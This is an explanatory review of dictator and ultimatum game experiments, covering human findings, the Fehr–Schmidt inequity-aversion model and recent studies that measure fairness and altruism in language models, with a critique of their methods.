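# Dictator and Ultimatum Games as Tests of Fairness and Altruism in Language Models

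## The two games and how people play them

The dictator game and the ultimatum game are short experiments in which two players divide a sum of money. Economists use them to measure generosity and fairness, because players have few reasons to give money away except concern for the other player or fear of how that player will react. Since 2023, researchers have also run the games with language models. They want to know whether a model that can describe fairness also divides money fairly, and whether its choices help predict how it would bargain or allocate resources on someone's behalf. Some also hope to use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. These uses all depend on what can be inferred about players from how they divide the money, which economists had already studied in humans for decades.

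### The rules and the self-interested benchmark

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, gets a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say in the outcome. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) point out in *Dictator game giving* that "game" is a bit of a misnomer, because only one player makes a decision. Neither player knows who the other is, so the dictator cannot hope for a favour in return.

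The ultimatum game adds a step in which the second player, the responder, accepts or rejects the division offered by the first player, the proposer. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Some experimenters show the responder an actual offer, while others ask beforehand for the smallest share the responder would accept (the minimum acceptable share) and apply that answer to the proposer's offer.

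A dictator who cares only about its own money gives nothing. In the ultimatum game, a self-interested responder takes ten cents rather than nothing. A self-interested proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Economists use these choices as a benchmark for pure self-interest and measure how far real players depart from it.

The benchmark's prediction of a tiny offer needs an extra assumption, that the proposer dismisses any threat to refuse it because a selfish responder would accept the offer once it was made. Suppose instead that a responder plans to refuse anything below half, and the proposer believes this. A selfish proposer then does best to offer half, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Güth and Kocher (2013) note in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any division can be an equilibrium in this sense. A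 generous offer can therefore come from a completely selfish proposer who expects the responder to refuse a lower one.

Researchers like to run both games because the dictator and the proposer face the same choice of how much to hand over, except that the responder can veto the proposer's offer. If a person gives 30% as dictator and offers 45% as proposer, fear of rejection cannot explain the 30%, since nobody could reject it. But it is the obvious explanation for the other 15 percentage points.

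### How people divide the money

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Their 21 proposers offered 37% on average, according to Falk's summary in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, and seven offered exactly half. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, list a rejection rate of 9.5%, which is two of the 21 offers. One of the rejected offers was 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

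Later experiments mostly found larger offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries, and found an average offer of 40.4% of the sum. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 26%, among men in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58%. Responders rejected 16.2% of offers on average, but rejection rates varied much more than offers did, from zero to 40%. Rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to name a minimum acceptable share in advance than when they responded to an actual offer.

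Acceptance falls steeply as offers shrink, which an average rejection rate doesn't show. Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, but that acceptance drops quickly towards zero once the offer is below 20%. The most common offer is an even split. Because people often reject low offers, a proposer earns the most money by offering either about 40% or half, which is roughly what proposers do. Human offers in the ultimatum game are therefore weak evidence of generosity by themselves. The rejections are harder to explain by self-interest, since a responder who turns down 20% of the sum gives up that money and leaves both players with nothing.

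Players also seem to treat the money as a windfall that belongs to both of them. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles, so that proposers had paid for theirs, hardly anyone offered an even split, and offers clustered around a third of the money.

The usual reference point for the dictator game is *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994), which reports experiments on both games, with and without real payment. If a taste for fairness fully explained ultimatum offers, dictators should give as much as proposers offer. With real money at stake, the two sets of choices differed significantly, so fairness alone could not explain the offers. Doubling the sum did not change this, but the ultimatum results did not replicate when players were unpaid. This complicates comparisons between people and language models, which have no use for money.

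Bolton and colleagues report that in the paid $10 version, 79% of dictators still gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. Giving was much lower in another experiment, by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, in which dictators sealed their gifts in envelopes so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Two thirds left nothing and fewer than 6% left half. Economists disagree about whether the secrecy or the wording of the instructions made the difference, and Bolton and colleagues found no effect of being observed in their own test.

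*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled a much larger set of experiments and found that dictators gave about 28% on average. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-examined the same material in 2014 and found the results robust with one exception. Letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it lowers giving, an effect that Engel had reported as statistically insignificant. Compared with an average ultimatum offer of 40%, the 28% figure suggests that the veto adds about 12 percentage points to what people give. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different experiments, and people may feel less generous towards an opponent who can punish them than towards someone who depends on them entirely.

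### The Fehr–Schmidt model

To turn such choices into a measure of a player's preferences, economists need an explicit account of what the player wants. The most cited one comes from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people care about equity as well as about their own earnings. With two players, a person's utility (a number that is higher for outcomes the person likes better) is

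own money − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the other is behind).

Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. The envy parameter, α, is how much a player dislikes having less than the other, and the guilt parameter, β, is how much a player dislikes having more. A player with both at zero is the self-interested player of the benchmark. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β). They also assumed that β lies between 0 and 1, since a player with β above 1 would destroy some of their own money just to reduce a lead.

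Consider a dictator with a sum of 10 who gives away x, where x is at most 5. The dictator keeps 10 − x, the other player gets x, and the dictator is ahead by 10 − 2x. Utility is therefore

U = (10 − x) − β(10 − 2x).

Each extra unit given costs the dictator one unit of money but closes the gap by two, which is worth 2β. Giving pays if 2β is more than 1, that is, if β is above 1/2. Here is the calculation for a dictator with β = 0.3 and one with β = 0.6:

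| Gift | Dictator keeps | Dictator's lead | Utility if β = 0.3 | Utility if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With β = 0.3, every unit given lowers the dictator's utility, so the dictator gives nothing. With β = 0.6, every unit given up to 5 raises it, so the dictator gives half. Giving more would cost money and leave the dictator with less than the recipient. With β = 0.5, the dictator is indifferent among all gifts from 0 to 5.

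An even split therefore shows very little about how strongly a player dislikes being ahead. A dictator with β = 0.51 and one with β = 0.95 both give 5, so the split shows only that β is above 1/2, and repeating it a hundred times adds no information. Similarly, a gift of nothing shows only that β is below 1/2.

To narrow the range of β, an experimenter has to lower the payoff from equality. Suppose the dictator must choose between keeping all 10 and both players getting 4. Keeping everything has a utility of 10 − 10β and the equal outcome has a utility of 4, so a dictator who picks equality must have β above 0.6. If the dictator still picks equality when each player gets just 2, β must be above 0.8. A series of such choices can narrow β to a smaller range than the ordinary dictator game can.

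Responders are more informative. If the responder accepts an offer s of at most 5, the proposer ends up ahead by 10 − 2s, and the responder's utility is s − α(10 − 2s). Rejection leaves both with nothing and a utility of zero. The responder accepts when

s ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α).

The threshold is 2.5 for α = 0.5 and 10/3, about 3.3, for α = 1. It rises towards 5 as envy gets stronger but never exceeds it. Because each value of α has its own threshold, we can calculate a responder's α from its minimum acceptable share if that share is below half and the Fehr–Schmidt model describes the responder.

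A proposer's offer can reflect either its own guilt (β) or the envy it expects from the responder. A proposer with β above 1/2 offers half out of guilt. One with β below 1/2 offers the least it expects the responder to accept, which is also close to half if it expects the responder to be very envious. The dictator game removes this ambiguity because the recipient cannot reject the split, but an even split there shows only that β is above 1/2.

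The formula is a convenient yardstick, but it describes most people only roughly. The most common gift in the $10 experiment was $3, which a dictator following the formula would choose only if β were exactly 1/2. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) note in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* that the straight-line version predicts dictators will either keep everything or give half, whereas people usually choose something in between, and that some economists have added curved terms for this reason.

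### Human values of the two parameters

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 estimates of α, the envy parameter, and β, the guilt parameter, from 40 articles. The weighted averages are 0.467 for envy (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for guilt (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). Some later papers swap the letters, so it is safer to rely on the words "envy" and "guilt". An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, gave 0.426 for envy based on a smaller set of estimates, and that figure is also cited.

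If every dictator had the average β of 0.331, the formula would predict that they give nothing, but real dictators give more than a quarter on average. Differences between people can explain this. To match earlier ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have β = 0, 30% have β = 0.25 and 40% have β = 0.6. Only the last group gives half and the rest give nothing, so the average gift is 20%, even though the average β is well under 1/2. They assumed α values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for 30% of people each, and 4 for the remaining 10%. With these values, 70% of responders would refuse an offer of 20%, 40% would refuse 30%, and 10% would refuse 40%, which is fairly close to how people respond.

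Actual estimates vary even more than that. Of the 145 estimates of α in the meta-analysis, 57 were zero or negative, meaning no dislike of being behind. The average α was higher in games against another decision-maker (about 0.83) than in tasks where one person chose an allocation (0.24), while the average β was lower in games (0.23) than in individual choices (0.37). People seem to feel less guilt about being ahead of an opponent than of a passive recipient, so a dictator's gift probably overstates the generosity in the same person's ultimatum offer.

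### Terms for language models

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word or fragment of a word that could come next in a text. It produces an answer by picking one after another. The prompt is the text it receives. In these experiments the prompt usually contains the rules of the game and a question, such as how much of $10 the model would give. A system prompt contains standing instructions that come before the user's message. An experimenter can use it to tell the model, for instance, that it is a selfish negotiator.

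Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word, so repeated runs give nearly the same answer. At higher settings, less probable answers appear more often. A hundred runs of one model can therefore produce a spread of gifts that looks like the spread among a hundred people, even though it comes from repeated sampling of a single system rather than from differences between individuals.

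Training on human feedback usually comes after a model has learned to predict text. People compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust it to produce more answers like those the raters preferred.

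## How the games are given to models, and what models choose

### The procedure

Experimenters present these games to language models as written instructions that specify the model's role (dictator, proposer or responder) and the stake. The instructions can be very short. In the dictator prompt from *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), the model receives an endowment in dollars, may transfer any portion to another anonymous participant, and is told to reply with a single whole number. Other experimenters copy a full page of instructions from a human study, including the promise of a cash payment that the model will not receive. Responders usually have to name a minimum acceptable share.

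The experimenter then sends the same prompt many times, opening a new conversation each time so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, started with 100 repetitions of each prompt, then reduced the number to 50 because the answers varied so little.

Next, a script extracts a number from each answer, which is easier if the prompt specifies a format. Araujo and Uhlig asked for both the amount kept and the amount given away, and discarded answers in which the two did not add up to the total. The format can affect the result. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced a free choice of number with a list of 21 options, and the answers changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons.

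Some answers contain no usable number. A model may reply that an AI cannot make decisions, or explain the game without choosing anything. Experimenters usually drop these answers, and many keep querying until they have enough valid ones. Of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported how often this happened. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) could use only 188 of 300 ultimatum offers from GPT-3.5 Turbo at one stake size. If the model tends to give unusable answers when it would otherwise have offered little, the 188 usable offers overstate its generosity.

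Finally, the experimenter compares the model's average answer, or the full distribution of its answers, with human data. Most of these data come from earlier experiments, so the people and the model may have read different instructions.

### What repeated answers measure

Polachek and colleagues sent each version of their prompt to each model 150 times. In a study of 150 people, the standard error estimates how much the average would vary if the experimenter recruited another 150 from the same population. The standard errors in these papers instead estimate how much the average would vary if the experimenter repeated the same queries to the same model. More queries make the average more precise, but they don't measure how other models would respond, or how the same model would respond to different wording.

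Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an extreme case. As dictator with 20 rupees, it gave exactly half in all 300 answers. With 2,000 rupees it gave exactly 20% every time, and with 200,000 rupees it went back to exactly half. The standard error was zero for each amount, but nobody could have predicted the share given at one amount from the share given at the one before.

At a stake of 20,000 rupees, Sonnet's average was 35%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. 150 answers of 20% and 150 answers of 50% would produce the same figures. Half of the prompts at each stake mentioned that the player already had some money, so the spread may come only from two prompts that each got the same answer every time.

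Models differ a lot in how much their answers vary. Wang and colleagues measured this as the standard deviation of answers divided by the possible range, averaged over five decisions. It was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.110 for Qwen2.5-7B. The two larger models, GPT-4o (0.054) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.030), mostly repeated the same answers.

### The first experiments

In an early and much-cited test, *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 between 9 and 20 June 2023. They told it to act as an undergraduate to make it resemble the usual human participants. As dictator, the model was fairer than people. Dodivers and Rafai, in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, describe the result as a tendency to give away half. Brookins and DeBacker also tried the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other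 does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

Brookins and DeBacker concluded that the model tends towards fairness and cooperation. But they tested only one model, with one assigned character, and OpenAI kept updating it under the same name. An even split also doesn't show how strongly a player dislikes getting more than the other player.

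A model has nothing to gain from money. In December 2022, Johnson and Obradovich tried to address this problem in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) by playing for tokens, the units in which OpenAI sells the use of its models. They promised to buy more or fewer tokens depending on the model's answer. They tested text-davinci-003 and three weaker OpenAI models, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 and text-ada-001.

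Before playing the dictator game, the models did a task that tested whether they would take the most tokens when nobody else was affected. In the first version, a model could accept up to X tokens, so the best answer was X. In the second, it could refuse up to X tokens, so the best answer was 0. A model that copied the largest number in the prompt would do well in the first version and badly in the second. Text-davinci-003 gave the best answer in 92% of trials overall, while the weaker models did so in 16% to 19%. Text-babbage-001 gave the best answer in 37% of the "accept" trials and under 1% of the "refuse" trials, which looks more like copying numbers than trying to get the most tokens.

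As dictator, text-davinci-003 gave a median of 30%, close to the human average of 28%. It gave 32% to 36% to another AI model, 24% to a charity and 22% to the human experimenter. The weaker models gave a median of 1% or less. This is poor evidence of selfishness, because their most common gift was a single token, whatever the stake, and 1 was the lowest number the prompt listed for sharing.

Johnson and Obradovich compared the generosity towards other AI models to favouritism towards one's own group. However, the use of the gift changed along with the recipient, because they promised to spend the shared tokens on the other model in one case, to keep their monetary value in another, and to donate it in a third. It is also doubtful that the stakes were real for the model. The purchases were real, but the money went to OpenAI, and nothing in the experiment shows that a model benefits from the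 sale of its own services. The 92% result shows that text-davinci-003 could usually work out which answer led to more tokens, but not that it wanted them. The two researchers were more cautious in their later 2025 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which refers to "completions that simulate altruism".

### Ten models and an experiment in India

Polachek and colleagues used a more demanding human comparison, an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues published in 2011. It involved 916 people in villages in Northeast India, where low wages made it possible to offer very large stakes. The sums were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local pay. Average offers fell from 24.2% at the smallest stake to 17.4%, 14.4% and 12.1% as the stakes rose, though only 24 proposers played for the largest sum.

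These offers are far below the usual 40%. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how responders would react to low offers, so the instructions gave proposers the reasoning behind the self-interested benchmark, which leads to a tiny offer.

Polachek and colleagues gave nearly the same instructions to ten models, added a fifth stake of 200,000 rupees, and wrote a matching dictator game. They also set the player's existing wealth at either 0 or 493 rupees. They queried each model 150 times for every combination of game, stake and wealth, which produced 3,000 answers per model. Every prompt began by asking the model to respond as if human, so the answers may not reflect how the models would respond without that request.

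The averages below cover the four stakes that the Indian participants also faced.

| Model | Given as dictator | Offered as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
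| People in India | not tested | 19% |

Two of the paper's model names are probably wrong. Its list of model identifiers matches "GPT-5.1" to GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" to Claude Opus 4.5.

Only the first five models offered more as proposer than they gave as dictator, as people do and as fear of rejection would predict. Polachek and colleagues infer that the other five fail to grasp the strategic difference between the games. For GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, it is hard to find another explanation that makes the gap look sensible. GPT-4 gave half as dictator but offered only a quarter as proposer, when the other player could punish it by rejecting the offer. Only a guilt parameter of exactly 1/2 fits GPT-4's averages, because a player with enough guilt to give half as dictator would also offer half as proposer.

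Besides adding the veto, the ultimatum prompt included the argument that a responder who wants money will accept any offer. A model that accepted this argument would have had little reason to fear rejection and more reason to offer little. The split into two groups of five also doesn't hold at every stake. Sonnet 4.5 offered twice as much as proposer as it gave as dictator when the stake was 2,000 rupees, and GPT-3.5 Turbo offered less as proposer than it gave as dictator at 200,000.

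DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one example with 20 rupees, it wrote that people often reject offers below 20%, switched between several amounts, and settled on 5 rupees, though its most common offer was 1 rupee.

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its percentage offer each time the stakes rose, and it started at 6%. Most of the others varied erratically. Opus 4.1 offered 23% of 20 rupees, 37% of 200 and 8% of 2,000, while Kimi K1.5 offered 0.5% of 200 rupees and 19% of 2,000. It is hard to see what preference about fairness or risk could produce this pattern. More likely, the specific number in the prompt affects the offers in ways that have little to do with how much money is at stake.

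Prior wealth did not significantly change the Indian proposers' offers, but it lowered the offers of nine of the ten models, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5. One could imagine the opposite effect, since a richer player can better afford to be generous.

### Offers of more than half

Araujo and Uhlig used plainer prompts, without advice about the best strategy, and stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the opponent was a person or another AI. Their six models gave very different answers:

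| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini is close to the self-interested benchmark in both roles. At the other end, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B offered well over half. People rarely do this, and inequity aversion cannot explain it, because a proposer who offers more than half gives up money to create a new inequality. A proposer also doesn't need to offer that much to avoid rejection, since human responders almost always accept an even split.

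The models' explanations still often mention the risk of rejection. Mistral 7B, for example, recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to make acceptance more likely. Some explanations contain basic mistakes, such as calling the game zero-sum even though both players get nothing if the responder refuses, or recommending tit-for-tat in a single-round game. Araujo and Uhlig warn that the explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. They suspect that training on human feedback made the models too accommodating. That's plausible, but they did not test the same models before and after such training.

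Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44% is close to the human average, but its offers differ greatly depending on whom it plays for. A regression on stake and player type estimates that it offers about 92% of $10 when it plays for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advises a person. A company that tested the model in the first situation would learn very little about the advice it would give customers. The type of opponent also matters, but its effect varies by model. Facing a person instead of an AI raised the DeepSeek model's offers by 27 percentage points and lowered Gemma's by 24.

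Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Llama 3.2 3B's offers fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase. Gemma's offers rose with the stakes, and GPT-5 mini's barely changed.

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers left on the table. They assumed that a human responder accepts anything from 25% upwards, and that an AI responder accepts anything above the average minimum that the same model had named. The largest payoff available is then the total minus that threshold, and the forgone share is

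(largest available payoff − payoff earned) / largest available payoff.

For example, a proposer who offers a person half of $100 earns $50 but could have earned $75, forgoing a third of the possible earnings. When the models play for themselves against another AI, Llama 3.3 70B forgoes 96% by this measure and GPT-5 mini forgoes 8%.

The measure can overstate the loss on offers to people, who don't all switch from refusal to acceptance at 25%. A model that offers a person 40% may be playing quite well, since that is among the most profitable offers in human experiments, but the formula counts it as a 20% loss. The measure also doesn't distinguish between giving too much and offering too little. When GPT-5 mini advised a person playing against an AI, it forwent 96%, almost exactly as much as Llama, which made very generous offers. GPT-5 mini's offers were only around 1%. Most earned nothing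 under the scoring rule because they fell just short of the tiny minimum that GPT-5 mini itself had named as responder, and so counted as rejected.

### Models and people in all three roles

Wang and colleagues compared four models with a large set of human data from Mei and colleagues. Each model made 100 valid choices per role, with $100 to divide. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B gave more than people did as dictators, and GPT-4o gave $50 every time. As proposers, only Qwen offered more than people did. As responders, all but DeepSeek would accept less than people would, and GPT-4o was willing to take $1 in all 100 runs.

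GPT-4o therefore splits equally when it has all the power and asks for almost nothing when it has little. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, it behaves like a player with a lot of guilt and almost no envy, a combination that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people. "Fair" doesn't describe such a player very well, because a fair-minded person would usually object to a 99-to-1 split no matter who gets the 99.

Wang and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test. They repeatedly drew one choice from the model and one from a person, and checked which was more common among people. GPT-4o passed in every game. But this test favors typical answers. A model that always gave the most common human answer would never lose a comparison, so a model can pass while missing nearly all of the variation between people.

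### Results from 2026

Published results for the ordinary games appear to stop at models released in early 2026, so they don't cover the leading models at the end of that year. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 38 games. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, around the human average, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

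Affonso tested Claude Opus 4.5, among other models. If the identifier in Polachek and colleagues' list is right, the same model offered only 20% on average under the Indian instructions. The two experiments differ in several ways, including Affonso's use of repeated rounds, so we can't attribute the gap to the advice about low offers alone. But the gap does mean that neither number is the model's typical offer in general.

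Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open-weight models. Their average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60%, and seven of the twelve were within about three percentage points of an even split. Bin Tareaf set a margin of five percentage points in advance for counting a model as equivalent to people. Only Qwen2.5-14B met it for ultimatum offers, and no model met it for dictator gifts.

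Bin Tareaf also gave the models a fixed series of offers between 10% and 50%, instead of using the offers their own proposers made. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, while Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B rejected nearly all of them, even though a rejection left them with nothing. Envy cannot explain these rejections, since even a very envious player accepts an even split.

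## How wording, role and internal changes alter the choice

The two experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 differed in too many ways to show what influenced its offers. Other researchers have changed one part of the prompt at a time. Some have also kept the prompt the same and altered the model's internal activity while it answers.

### Small changes of wording

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game by hand and ran each one ten times on eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard version had $10 to divide and a one-line system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time. The units included several currencies, liters of water and kilograms of rice.

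Most choices centered on an equal split in every condition. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from it. Grok 3 mini, Gemini and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money, while Qwen2.5-7B was more likely than the others to keep the larger share. Gemini was especially sensitive to detail. It gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though both names refer to the same currency.

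Short system prompts made little difference to most models. Einwiller and colleagues also tested the long system prompts that four companies use in their own chatbots. DeepSeek's prompt made four models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude's had little effect on any model. The researchers tested each prompt only as a whole, so we don't know which instructions mattered. But a developer who tests a model with a bare prompt and then deploys it with a long one may find that it chooses differently.

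Each model answered in free text, then read its own answers and recorded how much it had kept and given, or whether it had refused. A model that mixed up the two amounts would record a gift of 30% as 70%. Some of the differences between models, and some of the gifts above half, could therefore be reading errors. Using a single judge for all eight models, with a human check on a sample, would have made the comparison more reliable.

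### Advising a player and being one

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models an unusual version of the dictator game. The first player offers a share of the pot and the second player accepts or rejects it, as in the ultimatum game. But if the second player rejects it, the first player keeps the whole pot. Rejecting an offer can only hurt the second player, so a self-interested first player offers nothing, as in the ordinary dictator game.

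A drawback of this version is that it looks very much like the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept 40–50%, and Gemma 3 justified a tiny offer on the grounds that the other player would probably take something rather than nothing. Neither consideration matters here, so an offer of half may come from a misplaced fear of rejection rather than from generosity.

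To check the models' understanding, Cook and colleagues ran a "pie game", in which the second player chooses which of the two portions to take. Even a selfish first player should then cut the pot in half, and the eight models they tested roughly did so. However, a model that always answers "half" would also pass this test.

They described the main game in three ways. In the first, the model was asked to help Player A choose an offer to Player B. In the second, it was told that it was Player A. In the third, it divided the pot with the user. The table shows the estimated share given when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, from a regression on 120 answers per model.

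| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Playing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
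| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models recommended giving almost nothing as advisers but gave about half as Player A. However, the adviser prompt also reminded the model that Player A wants as many points as possible, while the other two prompts stated no goal, so the stated goal could explain the whole difference.

OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away half the money even with that reminder. This is better described as bad advice than as generosity, because the money belongs to the client and giving it away goes against the client's stated aim.

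Cook and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models favor answers that users will like. If so, one might expect a model to give the user more than it gives Player B. Llama 4 Maverick did, but the two Mistral Small models gave the user much less.

### Estimating guilt and envy from the spread of answers

An even split only puts the guilt parameter above 1/2, so to get a more precise figure, Cook and colleagues assumed that each choice contains some random error. The probability that the model offers a share p is then proportional to

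exp(v(p) / λ),

where v(p) is the Fehr–Schmidt utility of the offer and λ is the amount of noise. A player whose guilt is barely above 1/2 loses almost nothing by offering 40% instead of half, so it should often do so. A player with strong guilt should rarely do so. In the same way, the frequency of offers above half carries information about envy.

Cook and colleagues use α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the usual letters, and report both as logarithms. For Mistral Small 3.1, they report 0.423 for guilt and 0.735 for envy. Converted to ordinary numbers and the usual letters, these are β = e^0.423 ≈ 1.53 and α = e^0.735 ≈ 2.09, both more than four times the human averages. Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could estimate, except Llama 4 Maverick, is more averse to inequality than people usually are. They couldn't estimate Gemma 3's parameters because it always offered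 nothing.

A guilt parameter of 1.53 is above the limit of 1 that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. A player with that parameter would rather destroy $10 than keep it all while the other player got nothing. This would be easy to test, but the experiment didn't give players the option to destroy money.

There is also a more basic problem with the method. Below half, each extra unit offered raises utility by 2β − 1. Above half, each extra unit lowers it by 1 + 2α. The predicted probabilities depend only on these two slopes divided by λ, so the offers pin down two quantities, while the equations contain three unknowns. Quite different players can therefore produce exactly the same pattern of offers:

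| | Guilt (β) | Envy (α) | Noise (λ) | (2β − 1) / λ | (1 + 2α) / λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.293 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| Alternative | 0.757 | 0.146 | 0.0732 | 7.0 | 17.7 |

The second player has much less envy than the average person and no wish to destroy money, but fits the offers equally well. The offers support only the weaker claim that a model which usually offers half has a guilt parameter above 1/2, and so above the human average. To separate guilt from noise, an experimenter would also have to vary how much money the player must give up to make the payoffs equal.

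### Personas

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, an earlier study of personas, Phelps and Russell (2024) told GPT-3.5 to be, for instance, a selfless philanthropist or a shrewd businessperson. They wrote three descriptions for each attitude and randomly varied details such as capitalization and pronouns. As dictator, the model gave an average of 44% with altruistic personas, 38% with cooperative ones, 5% with selfish ones and 3% with competitive ones. With a neutral description or none at all, it gave 18%. That 18% is far below the even splits that Brookins and DeBacker found in GPT-3.5, perhaps because Phelps and Russell's prompt said that the goal was to earn money for yourself.

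Cook and colleagues found much weaker effects when models played 60 fictional Americans from an NVIDIA dataset, each with a described age, job, education, home and character. They collected about 25,000 answers per model and calculated how much of the variation in offers depended on the persona. It was 65% for Gemma 3, but under 6% for the other six models in that analysis. Gemma 3 had given nothing without a persona, and usually gave something with one. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, still offered 45% and explained the offer in terms of her professional values.

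These results conflict less than they seem to. A philanthropist's description strongly suggests how to divide money, but you can infer very little about what someone would give from knowing that she is a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas. A model might well be right to ignore her age and job when dividing the pot. The weak effects show that demographic profiles are a poor tool for changing offers, not that models resist instructions to be selfish.

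### The same payoffs in a different setting

Masking had a larger effect. Cook and colleagues rewrote their game as a story about a currency trader who can offer an institutional buyer a discount. The trader receives the market value minus the discount if the buyer accepts, and sells at the full market price if the buyer refuses, so any discount is a gift, as any offer was in the original game. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick recommended no discount, and OLMo 2's offer fell from about half in the plain game to below 10%.

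But the masked prompt asks what the trader should choose, so it changes the model's role as well as the setting. The fair comparison is with the adviser version of the plain game. Scout and Maverick already recommended only 1% to 2% there, so the mask may have had almost no effect on them. The result for OLMo 2 is more convincing because OLMo 2 recommended 53% as an adviser in the plain game.

Other masks had less consistent effects. In one, a traveler with leftover yen could exchange them at full value or sell them to an acquaintance at a discount. Phi 4 recommended a discount of about 53%, as much as it had offered in the plain game. In another, a landlord could lower a tenant's rent. Gemma 3, which gave nothing in the plain game, suggested a reduction of about 12%. So masking doesn't always make a model more selfish, perhaps because models associate different settings with different normal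 discounts.

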